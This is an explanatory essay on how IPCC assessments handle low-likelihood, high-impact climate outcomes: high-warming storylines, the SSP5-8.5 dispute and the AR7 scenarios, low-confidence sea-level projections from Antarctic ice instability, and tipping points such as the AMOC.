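Earlier IPCC reports concentrated on the likely range of warming, partly because modelling centres contribute whatever models they have to a shared set of experiments, and nobody designs the collection to find the highest or lowest warming that is physically possible. AR6's chapter on projections therefore added a section on "low-likelihood, high-warming storylines", which also have their own box in the IPCC's *Technical Summary*.

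They defined a high-warming storyline by the top of the very likely warming range for each emissions scenario, and mapped it in two ways. First, they scaled up the average warming pattern of all the models until the global average reached that level. Second, they averaged the five models whose global warming came closest to it. They also made a "very high" storyline from models that warmed beyond the very likely range, four for a low-emissions scenario and five for the highest.

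Under the low-emissions scenario, SSP1-2.6, the best estimate of warming by 2081–2100 is 1.8 °C, and the high-warming storyline reaches 2.4 °C. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2 °C, so the world could make the emissions cuts in this scenario and still miss the goal by a wide margin. Under the highest scenario, SSP5-8.5, the best estimate is 4.4 °C and the high-warming storyline reaches 5.7 °C. In that storyline, the Amazon region and most land outside the tropics would be more than 6 °C warmer than in 1995–2014, and large parts of the Arctic more than 10 °C warmer. In the very high storyline, parts of the Amazon region warm by more than 8 °C.

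Rainfall changes are also about 30 to 40 per cent larger than in the best estimate under SSP5-8.5. Annual rainfall increases by more than 30 per cent in many regions north of 50° N and falls by more than 30 per cent around the Mediterranean, depending on the season. Individual models disagree about whether parts of Australia, India and West Africa will become wetter or drier, so their average shows little change there. Most individual models show drying over more land than the average does. A planner who used only the averaged map would therefore prepare for milder changes than nearly any model projects.

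The two ways of building the high storyline also place the extra heat differently. Under SSP5-8.5, warming exceeds the best estimate most in the tropics with one method and on land further from the equator with the other. This hardly matters for global averages, but it matters a great deal for deciding where crops are at risk.

Unlike the usual kind, these storylines come close to having a probability. In IPCC terms, warming above the very likely range for a given emissions scenario is "extremely unlikely", meaning it has a probability below 5 per cent, but it can't be ruled out. The models behind the very high-warming storyline tend to overestimate the warming observed so far, which is a reason for doubt, although some represent the present climate well.

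The section also leaves out a good deal:

- It covers annual average temperature and rainfall. Seasonal changes and extremes can be larger, and the authors mention sea ice, soil moisture and sea level without working them through.
- It doesn't include the worst case for each region, which could depend on shifts in winds or on drying soils as much as on global warming.
- The model runs used fixed carbon dioxide concentrations, so a weakening of the land and ocean sinks could not add to the warming.
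- Harm to people is outside its scope, as for most of WGI.

The carbon-cycle omission is probably the most serious one for estimating how hot the world could get, because weaker carbon sinks would make the high-warming storyline hotter for the same emissions.

### The dispute over SSP5-8.5

In the SSP5-8.5 scenario, carbon dioxide emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes a year by 2100. SSP5 is the fifth "shared socioeconomic pathway", in which economies grow quickly on fossil fuels, and 8.5 is the extra heating by 2100 in watts per square metre. The scenario replaced RCP8.5, which was published in 2011 and used in AR5. In RCP8.5, emissions tripled and coal use rose fivefold by 2100.

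Critics doubt that the world could burn as much coal as RCP8.5 assumes. Hausfather, Peters and Forster recount that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi questioned in 2017 whether recoverable reserves were large enough, since the scenario had people turning coal into vehicle fuel once oil ran short. In 2020, as clean energy became cheaper and coal use levelled off, Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the scenario as the most likely outcome. It had never been the most likely outcome, since its designers chose it to represent about the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy available at the time. Energy modellers and climate scientists communicated badly, and many people came to call it "business as usual".

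Kemp and colleagues make the best case for keeping RCP8.5. They argue that risk management requires a scenario near the edge of what is possible, because planners need to know the worst outcome. They also point out that RCP8.5 matched cumulative emissions up to their time of writing more closely than the other pathways, and that faster economic growth could make it 35 per cent more likely. They accept that cheaper renewable energy and climate policy may bring emissions below it.

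The last two points are weaker than they look. Scenarios differ little in their early years, so a good match until 2020 is little evidence about 2100, and a small probability is still small after a 35 per cent increase. Their better argument concerns the carbon cycle. Thawing permafrost, burning forests and weaker natural sinks could raise concentrations even if people emit less, so a high-concentration scenario could be physically possible whatever happened to coal. But the feedbacks would have to be very large to make up for the lower emissions. One study in AR6's chapter on projections found that carbon from thawing permafrost may amplify warming by up to 17 per cent by 2300. That is only one of several feedbacks, but its effect is much smaller than that of doubling human emissions.

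The critics are right that SSP5-8.5 is a poor forecast, and Kemp and colleagues are right that someone has to study very hot worlds. Researchers can do that without claiming that the emissions are plausible. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, argues that tens of thousands of studies that used the old scenarios now need careful reconsideration. Much of that work can still be used if researchers report the results by warming level. The IPCC explains that regional patterns of temperature and rainfall at a given level of global warming are largely the same regardless of when or how the world reaches it. A study of heat in a 4 °C world therefore remains useful even if its dates are wrong. This approach doesn't work for ice sheets and sea level, which respond over centuries and depend on the path of warming.

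### The highest scenario for AR7

Van Vuuren and colleagues state that SSP5-8.5's emissions have become implausible, citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. US President Donald Trump responded online that a UN climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. But the IPCC hadn't made the decision. The scenarios come from a WCRP project, and the IPCC assesses the studies that use them.

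The new set has seven scenarios named after their emissions. The highest, called High, is meant to be "as high as plausible". In it, governments roll back climate policy and cooperate less, and renewable energy gets cheaper more slowly. The designers found that SSP3, a world of rival regions, and SSP5 produced similar emissions. They based High on SSP3 because adaptation is harder there, which makes it more useful for studying risk. Medium keeps the policies in force in 2025. The table shows Hausfather's calculations, with SSP5-8.5 for comparison.

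| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100: median (5th–95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (AR6) | about 7,600 | 4.6 °C (3.5–6.2) |
| High | 3,820 | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | 2,814 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-Low | 2,566 | 2.8 °C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-to-Low | 1,757 | 2.3 °C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | 673 | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | 384 | 1.7 °C (1.2–2.5) |
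| Very Low | 310 | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |

The highest scenarios behind AR4, AR5 and AR6 all gave 4.6 to 4.9 °C of warming in the same model, so this is the first large drop. Part of it reflects progress, since Hausfather, Peters and Forster estimate that policy and technology have lowered expected warming in 2100 by about 0.7 °C. The rest of the 1.7 °C gap between the old highest scenario and current policies exists because the old scenario was never a likely baseline. A reader who compared only the highest projections in AR6 and AR7 could conclude that the climate had turned out to be less dangerous, even though the estimate of its sensitivity had hardly changed.

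Pielke points out that the fossil emissions in the High scenario fell again between the April 2026 draft and the final version, from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes. Hausfather's median warming for 2100 was 3.3 °C in both versions, so the cut seems to have affected temperature less than its size suggests. Pielke also expects political pressure on scientists to find other reasons for high warming, such as a higher climate sensitivity, though he allows that these changes may be scientifically justified. The possibility of political pressure is a good reason for AR7 to show exactly which evidence changed any estimate, but it doesn't justify distrusting research on the tail.

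Pielke says the designers also declared SSP3-7.0, AR6's second-highest scenario, implausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues name only SSP5-8.5 in their statement. But they intend the High scenario to be as high as is plausible, and SSP3-7.0 has about a third more cumulative emissions than High, so Pielke's reading follows from the design.

The upper limit of the scenario range is still a judgement. The High scenario uses considerably more fossil fuel than the known reserves that companies can extract at today's prices, though less than the estimated total resources. Van Vuuren and colleagues also exclude climate damage from all the scenarios, so that researchers who study impacts don't count it twice. High is therefore plausible only if 3 °C of warming has no effect on economies or politics, an assumption that is least believable for this scenario. Damage might shrink economies and cut emissions,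 or it might break up international cooperation and raise them. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that the real future could fall outside their range.

A scenario with moderate warming in 2100 can reach extreme warming later if emissions never stop. Hausfather calculates that the High scenario has about a 60 per cent chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 and a 20 per cent chance of passing 5 °C by then. Its chance of passing 4 °C rises to around 95 per cent by 2300. Even the Medium scenario has a one-in-four chance of passing 4 °C by 2150.

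### How the two sources combine

The eventual warming from carbon dioxide is the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) multiplied by the number of times the concentration has doubled from its pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million (ppm), or ECS × log₂(C/280) for a concentration of C ppm. If the sensitivity is 3 °C, a concentration of about 706 ppm would eventually warm the planet by 4 °C. If it is 4.5 °C, about 518 ppm would be enough. This calculation leaves out other gases and the cooling effect of particle pollution, but it shows that if sensitivity is high, much lower emissions can cause the same warming.

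The effect by 2100 is smaller, because oceans take centuries to warm. Scientists measure this faster warming with the transient climate response, which is the warming when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled. Forster and colleagues put it at 1.8 °C, with a very likely range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C. The top of that range is a third above the best estimate, compared with two-thirds for equilibrium sensitivity.

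Even so, the scenarios' warming ranges overlap heavily. Under Medium-to-Low, people emit less than half as much carbon dioxide as under High and reach net-zero emissions around 2100. But if the climate responds strongly, at the 95th percentile, the world still warms by 3.3 °C, the median for High. The same response under Medium brings 3.9 °C, well above that median. AR6's model results overlapped similarly. Kemp and colleagues note that the hottest quarter of results for SSP3-7.0 is substantially hotter than the coolest quarter for SSP5-8.5.

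The IPCC illustrated this in AR6 by pairing each scenario with high, medium and low warming and showing how risks grow over time in each case. The illustration leaves out how vulnerable society would be in each scenario, so it shows only the climate's contribution to risk.

The overall chance of passing 4 °C this century depends on how likely each scenario is. Hausfather puts the chance at about 3 per cent under Medium, and a lognormal curve through the figures in the table gives about 14 per cent under High. If High has a 10 per cent chance of coming true and Medium has the other 90, the overall chance is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 14, or about 4 per cent. Two-thirds of that comes from Medium, so a planner who looked only at High would miss most of the risk. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the overall chance is about 8 per cent. Both sets of weights are invented and leave out every other possible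 future.

The new models may produce a wider range of warming under each scenario. For the first time, the designers have asked modelling groups to start from carbon dioxide emissions, where their models allow it, and calculate the concentration, which adds uncertainty about the carbon cycle to the results. The WCRP's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100, even though the highest scenario is now lower.

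In AR7, the subject will fall mainly to WGI's fifth chapter, on scenarios, climate sensitivity and global temperature, according to the IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution*. Neither this chapter's outline nor the outline of the new chapter on low-likelihood, high-impact events mentions high-warming storylines or an overall probability of reaching a given temperature. The two writing teams will therefore have to decide which of them, if either, covers the possibility that the climate proves much more sensitive than expected.

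## Sea-level rise: projections the IPCC holds with low confidence

Because AR6's authors could not assess a likelihood for rapid ice loss, they tried something new and published two ranges of sea-level rise for the same emissions scenario. The medium-confidence range covers only the processes that ice-sheet models represent reasonably well. The low-confidence range adds disputed ways in which Antarctica could lose ice much faster. Under SSP5-8.5, the medium-confidence range ends at about 1 metre of global rise by 2100 and the low-confidence range at 1.6 metres. By 2150, the upper ends are 1.9 and 4.8 metres. (AR6 measures the rise from the average sea level of 1995–2014.)

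### Why ice sheets are hard to project

Melting glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater, both of which scientists understand fairly well, caused most of the sea-level rise between 1901 and 2018, according to Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues in *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change*, the WGI chapter on the subject. The danger of a much larger rise comes mainly from West Antarctica, where much of the ice rests on bedrock far below sea level. Complete collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would raise sea level by more than 3 metres, according to *Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier and sea-level rise* (2025), by the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a British and American research programme.

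Where these glaciers meet the ocean, the ice lifts off the bed at a "grounding line" and continues as a floating ice shelf. The shelves hold back the ice behind them. If warm seawater or surface meltwater destroys them, two mechanisms could speed up the loss:

- Marine ice sheet instability. Where the bed slopes down towards the interior, a retreating grounding line moves into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster. The retreat then feeds itself until the bed rises again.
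- Marine ice cliff instability. If a shelf breaks up quickly, it can leave a cliff too tall to support its own weight. The cliff collapses and, on the same kind of bed, exposes a taller one behind it.

Glaciologists disagree about how tall an ice cliff has to be before it collapses. *Modeling ice cliff stability using a new Mohr-Coulomb-based phase field fracture model* (2025) cites one calculation that a cliff on land can stand 220 metres high if the ice has no crevasses, but only 100 metres if it has them. Another analysis puts the threshold slightly above 100 metres in many cases and at 145 to 285 metres in undamaged ice. Many more glaciers could collapse this way if the threshold is near 100 metres than if it is near 250.

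*AR6 WGI Chapter09* assigns medium confidence to simulations of marine ice sheet instability, but low confidence to projections of the melting and shelf break-up that would trigger it. For ice cliff instability, it assigns low confidence to both the simulations and the projections of the trigger. Only one Antarctic glacier, Crane Glacier, has retreated in a way that fits the cliff hypothesis, after the Larsen B ice shelf in front of it collapsed. In simulations that remove every Antarctic ice shelf and prevent regrowth, marine ice sheet instability alone raises sea level by 2 to 10 metres in 500 years, mostly in the first century or two. The timing of this rise therefore depends heavily on when the shelves are lost, and the IPCC did not expect widespread loss before 2100.

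### How earlier reports handled the missing ice

The glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 of a "threat of disaster" from West Antarctica. In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) trace how the IPCC has treated the subject since then. Many of them had written the IPCC's sea-level chapters, so the paper is partly an account of their own choices. The first three IPCC reports left rapid ice-sheet changes out of their projection tables and called a large contribution this century improbable ("very unlikely" in 2001).

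By 2007, researchers had observed changes in the ice sheets that existing models couldn't explain. AR4 concluded that the likelihood of faster ice flow could not be assessed, so it gave neither a best estimate nor a likely range for sea level. The SPM's table showed the spread of model results, under a header stating that it excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". AR4 also estimated that faster discharge might add up to 0.17 metres by the end of the century under the highest scenario, but did not include this in the totals.

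Some commentators called AR4 courageous for refusing to give a likely range that the science couldn't support. Others objected that a range that included only some ice processes would confuse people. Kopp and colleagues think that some users may have planned using only the partial range, because AR4's figures and tables did not convey the rest of the uncertainty. The British government's 2009 assessment avoided this problem by developing a separate high-end scenario for contingency planning and monitoring.

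AR5 went back to a likely range, 0.49 to 0.95 metres by 2100 under its highest scenario when measured from AR6's baseline. It warned that only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level could push the rise substantially higher this century, and expressed medium confidence that the extra would not exceed "several tenths of a metre". This warning appeared in the chapter, its main table and the SPM.

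Readers misunderstood both the range and the warning. AR5 took the range that covered 90 per cent of the model results and called it "likely", to allow for errors that the models share. This meant that the chance of a rise outside the range was roughly one in three. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on AR5's numbers and had no IPCC author to help interpret them. Four took the range to have a 90 per cent probability, and none read it as intended. If the remaining probability splits evenly between the two ends, those four assessments implied a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 0.95 metres, when AR5 meant about 17 per cent. Four of the five considered extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one of them cited the IPCC's warning as the reason.

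Meanwhile, US state and city governments were trying other formats. California in 2017 and New York City in 2018 put a high-end scenario with no probability next to their probabilistic projections. Maryland included the results of an ice-cliff model in draft tables, then moved them to the text out of concern that the tables would hide the difference in confidence. That concern is reasonable, but AR5's experience suggests that planners overlook results that appear only in the text. New Jersey combined competing distributions into a single set of bounds, which is close to what AR6 did two years later.

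The IPCC's 2019 special report on the ocean and ice, published in between, raised the top of the likely range to about 1.1 metres under the highest scenario. The IPCC left out ice cliffs because it didn't know when the ice shelves would break up. The report also advised people who decide on critical infrastructure to consider sea levels above the likely range, including estimates from methods with lower confidence. Rises well below a metre matter too. The report found that sea levels that used to occur once a century would occur at least once a year in many places by 2050, whatever the emissions.

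### How AR6 built the two ranges

AR6 calculated four probability distributions for sea level, each treating the ice sheets differently. The medium-confidence range comes from two large comparisons of ice-sheet models, ISMIP6 and LARMIP-2. These differ mainly in how strongly a warmer ocean melts the ice shelves from below, and AR6 could not determine which was more realistic.

The low-confidence range adds two more sources. Robert DeConto and colleagues published a model in 2021 in which surface meltwater breaks up ice shelves and the exposed cliffs then collapse. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published an expert elicitation in 2019, formally collecting specialists' probability judgements about ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica if warming settles at 2 °C or 5 °C. The IPCC matched these warming levels to SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5.

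The table shows what each source gives for Antarctica's contribution by 2100 under SSP5-8.5, in metres.

| Source | Median | 17th–83rd percentile |
|---|---|---|
| ISMIP6 | 0.08 | 0.03–0.14 |
| LARMIP-2 | 0.15 | 0.05–0.34 |
| Ice-cliff model (DeConto) | 0.34 | 0.19–0.53 |
| Expert elicitation (Bamber) | 0.21 | 0.02–0.56 |

To combine distributions that disagree, the authors used a "probability box", which gives a range from the lowest of the 17th percentiles to the highest of the 83rd percentiles. For the medium-confidence sources, the range is 0.03 to 0.34 metres, with a median of 0.12 metres, the average of the two sources' medians. With all four sources, the range widens to 0.02 to 0.56 metres.

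The method does not require anyone to estimate the probability of ice-cliff collapse. Each of the distributions puts at least 66 per cent of its probability between the box's outer bounds, so the IPCC could call the medium-confidence range "likely" in its ordinary sense, without AR5's adjustment. The IPCC gave the low-confidence range no likelihood label because too much of it depends on a single model and a single expert elicitation.

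The box doesn't give a single probability of exceeding any particular height. Bamber's experts estimate about a 17 per cent chance of a total rise above 1.6 metres by 2100 under SSP5-8.5, and the other three distributions give a lower chance. The box doesn't indicate which of the four is right, and the true probability could lie outside their range. A cost-benefit calculation needs a single distribution, so analysts have to run it several times with different distributions or use another method.

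For total sea-level rise, the IPCC gives these medians and 17th–83rd percentile ranges, in metres.

| Year and scenario | Models without ice cliffs | With DeConto's ice-cliff model | With Bamber's elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2100, SSP1-2.6 | 0.44 (0.32–0.62) | 0.41 (0.35–0.48) | 0.53 (0.38–0.79) |
| 2100, SSP5-8.5 | 0.77 (0.63–1.01) | 0.99 (0.82–1.19) | 1.00 (0.70–1.60) |
| 2150, SSP1-2.6 | 0.68 (0.46–0.99) | 0.74 (0.62–0.91) | 0.84 (0.56–1.34) |
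| 2150, SSP5-8.5 | 1.32 (0.98–1.88) | 3.48 (2.57–4.82) | 1.79 (1.22–2.94) |
| 2300, SSP1-2.6 | 0.6–1.5 | 1.4–2.1 | 1.0–3.1 |
| 2300, SSP5-8.5 | 2.2–5.9 | 9.5–16.2 | 2.4–6.3 |

The low-confidence range for sea-level rise under SSP5-8.5 is 0.6 to 1.6 metres in 2100 and 1.0 to 4.8 metres in 2150. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles is wider, at 0.5 to 2.3 metres in 2100 and 0.9 to 5.4 metres in 2150. The IPCC had low confidence in every projection for 2300. Under SSP5-8.5, it projected a rise of 1.7 to 6.8 metres by then without ice-cliff collapse and up to 16 metres with it.

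The upper end of the low-confidence range for 2100 comes from Bamber's experts, while the upper ends for 2150 and 2300 come from the ice-cliff model. If glaciologists showed that the cliffs don't collapse, the 2100 figure would stay at 1.6 metres, but the 2150 figure would drop from 4.8 metres to 2.9. The two sources may not be fully independent, because DeConto and a colleague published an earlier version of the model in 2016, three years before the elicitation came out, and some of the experts may have had it in mind.

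The ice-cliff projections for 2300 start at 9.5 metres, and the others end by 6.8. A single range from 1.7 to 16 metres would mislead, because none of the methods projects a rise between 6.8 and 9.5 metres. It was right to report the two cases separately.

### What the Summary for Policymakers tells readers

The SPM gives the medium-confidence ranges first, then states that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 under SSP5-8.5 "cannot be ruled out" because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. Its sea-level figure shows this possibility as a dashed curve, which Canada proposed removing during the approval session. The curve, labelled a low-likelihood, high-impact storyline, follows the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence range, so it reaches 1.6 metres in 2100.

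Kopp and colleagues explain that the label here means the probability is "not well known", not that the IPCC assessed it as low.

In the chapter's storyline, strong warming breaks up the ice shelves earlier than projected, both instabilities begin abruptly around much of Antarctica, and Greenland also loses ice faster. Fox-Kemper and colleagues write that together these processes could add more than a metre of sea-level rise by 2100. They also expect the processes to occur together, because they all depend on how much the world and the poles warm. Treating them as independent would mean multiplying several small probabilities, which would greatly underestimate the risk.

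The paper also identifies Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica as a place to look for early warnings. The glacier is retreating towards deeper bedrock and would reach it in about 30 years at the rate the paper cites.

### Evidence since AR6

Most of the newer work on ice cliffs makes a rapid collapse look less likely. When AR6 was written, there was already evidence that cliffs fail only if a shelf disappears very quickly, and that steep cliffs in Greenland often turn into short floating tongues instead of collapsing. *Risk of Marine Ice Cliff Collapse Depends on Upstream Ice Thickness*, a summary by the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, describes a 2021 modelling study which found that quite small forces from sea ice and fallen debris could slow a collapse, although some patterns of ice flow would speed it up. A study of Thwaites Glacier led by Morlighem (2024) suggests that it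 may be possible to rule out the worst case, but does not conclude that the glacier is stable.

The most direct test is *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea* (2026), which applies a cliff-collapse formula to the part of West Antarctica that is losing ice fastest. At the tall fronts of fast glaciers, the modelled cliffs began to retreat, but the deforming ice soon lowered them and the retreat reversed. In slow-flowing areas where cliffs already stand more than 80 metres high, the formula produced a retreat that nobody has observed, so it seems to be wrong for some places where glaciologists can check it. But the test covers current conditions, while the high projections for 2150 assume a much hotter world that has lost its ice shelves.

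Other evidence makes the loss of those shelves more plausible. A University of Manitoba study, reported by SciTechDaily, traces how the Thwaites Eastern Ice Shelf has fractured and sped up over two decades as it came away from a feature that had held it in place. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration still calls Antarctica the biggest wild card. *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2026) reports that today's warming may already have committed about 40 per cent of West Antarctica's ice to long-term loss.

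These results are compatible because the dispute about ice cliffs is mostly about how fast the ice would be lost. The IPCC found that cliff collapse makes little difference to the total rise over many millennia, and it projects a rise of 4 to 10 metres over 2,000 years if warming peaks at 3 °C. Without cliff collapse, ice sheets could still lose most of the same ice, but coastal cities would have much longer to respond. AR7's authors will probably have good reason to lower the top of the range for 2150. The case for lowering the top of the 2100 range is weaker, since the elicitation doesn't show which processes the experts had in mind.

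### How planners use the ranges

AR6 gives the low-confidence projections as numbers in its main tables and figures because planners had overlooked AR5's sentence about extra ice loss. The extra loss was hardly new, since the IPCC describes the low-confidence range for 2100 as broadly consistent with AR5's "several tenths of a metre" above the likely range.

Planners tend to use only some columns of a projection table. California's 2018 guidance took the table from the state's scientific assessment, drew boxes around some of the columns, and recommended the 83rd percentile for decisions where people can tolerate some risk and the high-end scenario of about 2.5 metres where they can tolerate almost none. A federal task force had set that 2.5-metre limit in 2017, and lowered it to 2 metres in 2022 based on AR6. The new limit lies between the 83rd and 95th percentiles of AR6's low-confidence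 range for 2100, which suggests that the task force used that range and understood that its upper end is not a maximum.

One federal revision is weak evidence of how AR6's format affects coastal policy, and Kopp and colleagues think the question still needs study. They would consider the format a success if regional assessors interpreted the likely range correctly and also considered outcomes well above it. NASA and the IPCC have a public tool that shows both ranges for individual places, which should help.

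The low-confidence range matters more the longer a project has to last. For 2050 under SSP5-8.5, the medium-confidence range is 0.20 to 0.29 metres and the low-confidence range is 0.20 to 0.40 metres, so the builder of a pumping station with a 25-year life can allow for the difference with about 10 centimetres of extra height. For a port that has to work in 2150, the upper ends of the ranges differ by nearly 3 metres. Building for that now would be expensive, so it makes more sense to leave room for higher defences and decide later.

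AR6 also shows when the sea could reach a given height. Under SSP5-8.5, the medium-confidence projections show a rise of 1 metre between about 2100 and 2150, but it could come by about 2080 if low-confidence processes are included. Including them also moves the earliest date in the likely range for a 2-metre rise from about 2160 to 2110. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, many regard this format as more useful for adaptation planning, and the IPCC arranged the sea-level projections so that WGII's readers could develop strategies that change as evidence comes in.

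AR6 has low-confidence projections only for SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5, because the studies behind them covered little else. Current policies lead to emissions between the two. The ice-cliff model has one result in between, for the moderate scenario RCP4.5, in which Antarctica adds only 0.09 metres by 2100, compared with 0.34 under RCP8.5. The cliffs must start to matter somewhere between those two scenarios, a range that probably includes AR7's new High scenario. Now that the scenario designers have called SSP5-8.5 implausible, some planners may discard the low-confidence range along with it. That would be a mistake until someone has calculated what the disputed processes would do at 3 to 4 °C.

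### What other extremes could borrow

The side-by-side layout is the simplest feature to copy. Any chapter with a well-supported range can print a wider one in the next column and list the processes each includes. Chapters could present rainfall, fire and the extra warming from weaker carbon sinks this way, if modellers have published numbers for them.

The probability box needs at least two numerical distributions that authors consider worth including, and many extremes have only one or none. It also suits sea level unusually well, because the total is a sum of separate contributions in metres. The authors could change the ice-sheet estimates and keep those for glaciers and ocean expansion. The effects of a hotter world on food supply or conflict don't combine by simple addition.

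Neither a storyline nor a rough estimate of timing requires a probability distribution. A planner who can't learn the probability of an outcome may still learn the earliest decade in which it could plausibly occur.

Authors who use the box for other outcomes should print the source of each bound beside it. In AR6, readers have to compare two tables to find out that the 4.8-metre bound for 2150 comes from one ice-cliff model.

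## Tipping points and abrupt changes

The low-confidence sea-level range depends on glaciers whose retreat speeds itself up. AR6 examined fifteen parts of the climate system, including ice sheets, for abrupt or irreversible change. It gave two sets of numbers for sea level, but only a short judgment and a confidence level for most of the other parts.

### How a feedback produces a tipping point

Near the surface, the AMOC carries warm, salty water to the North Atlantic, where the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Salt helps make the water dense enough to sink. If rain and meltwater dilute it, less water sinks, the current slows and brings less salt, and the North Atlantic becomes fresher still. Oceanographers call this the salt-advection feedback. In 1961, the American oceanographer Henry Stommel used a simple model to show that such a system can have two stable states, as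 Keating recounts in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?*, a Carbon Brief explainer.

A simplified version needs only one equation. Suppose the flow has a strength of 1 when tropical and northern waters are equally salty, and a difference in saltiness, s, reduces it to 1 − s. Fresh water entering the north increases s at a rate f. The flow exchanges water between the two regions, which reduces s at a rate of s × |1 − s|, where |1 − s| is the size of the flow regardless of its direction. The flow is steady when the two rates are equal, so f = s × |1 − s|.

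| Fresh water entering the north (f) | Steady flow if the current starts strong | Steady flow if it has already collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.8 | −0.14 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | −0.20 |
| 0.26 | none | −0.21 |

While the current runs in its normal direction, s is below 1 and s(1 − s) can't exceed 0.25, so the strong current has no steady state if the supply of fresh water, f, is above 0.25. The current then slows and reverses, settling into a weak flow in the opposite direction (the negative numbers). If f drops back to 0.24, the flow stays at −0.20 instead of returning to 0.6. The strong current comes back only if f falls to zero or below. Scientists call this behaviour a tipping point, though the numbers here are illustrative.

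### Abrupt, irreversible and delayed changes

AR6 defines abrupt and irreversible change separately, and a tipping point does not always bring both. In its chapter on projections, a large-scale change is abrupt if it happens within a few decades or less, lasts for at least a few decades and has substantial impacts. A change is irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take much longer than that. The Greenland ice sheet would melt too slowly to count as abrupt, but the loss would last for millennia. Arctic winter sea ice could disappear abruptly and return within years or decades if the climate cooled.

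A third property is the delay between when a change becomes unavoidable and when people notice its full effects. In climate models, deep mixing in the North Atlantic collapses within 20 to 30 years, but the deep part of the AMOC takes 50 to 100 years to shut down (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026, *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*). Dense water that sank earlier keeps driving the return flow for about 50 years after the supply stops.

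Crossing a threshold also doesn't immediately commit a system to collapse. In the simple model, if f rises to 0.26 and falls back to 0.24 while the flow is still above 0.4, the current recovers. A temporary overshoot of a warming threshold could therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on how long it lasts and how quickly the system responds.

### What AR6 concluded about fifteen systems

For each system, AR6 assesses whether it could change abruptly, whether and how quickly it would recover if the forcing (the outside push, mainly from greenhouse gases) reversed, and how it will change this century if warming continues. It also describes how the assessment has changed since earlier reports. The table gives the findings on abrupt change and recovery, with the IPCC's confidence in brackets.

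| System | Could it change abruptly? | What happens if the forcing reverses? |
|---|---|---|
| Global monsoon | Yes, if the AMOC collapses (medium) | Recovers in years to decades (medium) |
| Tropical forest | Yes (low) | Irreversible for several decades (medium) |
| Boreal forest | Yes (low) | Irreversible for several decades (medium) |
| Permafrost carbon | Yes (high) | Irreversible for centuries (high) |
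| Arctic summer sea ice | No (high) | Recovers in years to decades (high) |
| Arctic winter sea ice | Yes (high) | Recovers in years to decades (high) |
| Antarctic sea ice | Yes (low) | Unknown (low) |
| Greenland ice sheet | No (high) | Irreversible for millennia (high) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet and shelves | Yes (high) | Irreversible for decades to millennia (high) |
| Ocean heat content | No (high) | Irreversible for centuries (very high) |
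| Sea level | Yes (high) | Irreversible for centuries (very high) |
| AMOC | Yes (medium) | Recovers within centuries (high) |
| Southern Ocean overturning | Yes (medium) | Recovers in decades to centuries (low) |
| Ocean acidification | Yes (high) | Recovers at the surface, irreversible for centuries to millennia at depth (very high) |
| Ocean oxygen loss | Yes (high) | Recovers at the surface, irreversible for centuries to millennia at depth (medium) |

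The assessment drew on physical understanding, evidence from ancient climates and several kinds of model run. In one set of experiments, modellers raised carbon dioxide by 1 per cent a year and then lowered it again to see what recovered. An earlier review had found abrupt changes in models of sea ice, ocean currents, land ice and ecosystems, but the models rarely agreed on which changes would occur.

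A "yes" in the second column means that abrupt change is possible, not that the IPCC expects it. The column on this century contains firmer statements. For example, under continued warming, the Arctic will likely lose all its summer sea ice, and a decline in frozen carbon is virtually certain, though the IPCC has low confidence in the net effect on carbon.

None of the columns gives the warming at which a system would tip or the probability that it will. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) noted the lack of temperature thresholds and made their own estimates. They put the AMOC's threshold between 1.4 and 8.0 °C of warming, with low confidence.

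The table summarises sections in several chapters, and readers need those sections to understand it. The AMOC row cites the chapters on projections, the water cycle and the ocean, but omits the IPCC's low confidence in its figures for the AMOC's decline. The text after the table ends with a warning that models may be too stable, and so may underestimate abrupt change in general. Someone who copies the row into a briefing will probably miss both caveats. Thomas Stocker, a former Co-Chair of WGI, told the 2025 Paris workshop that AR6's assessment was very comprehensive but distributed across the report, according to the WMO proceedings.

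### AR6's verdict on the AMOC

AR6 found that the AMOC will very likely weaken this century under every emissions scenario. Its models project an average decline by 2100 of 24 per cent (range 4 to 46 per cent) under low emissions and 39 per cent (range 17 to 55 per cent) under very high emissions. The IPCC has medium confidence that there will be no abrupt collapse before 2100.

This verdict would still hold if a shutdown began in 2060 and finished in 2150. Planners also cannot learn from it whether the chance of collapse is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

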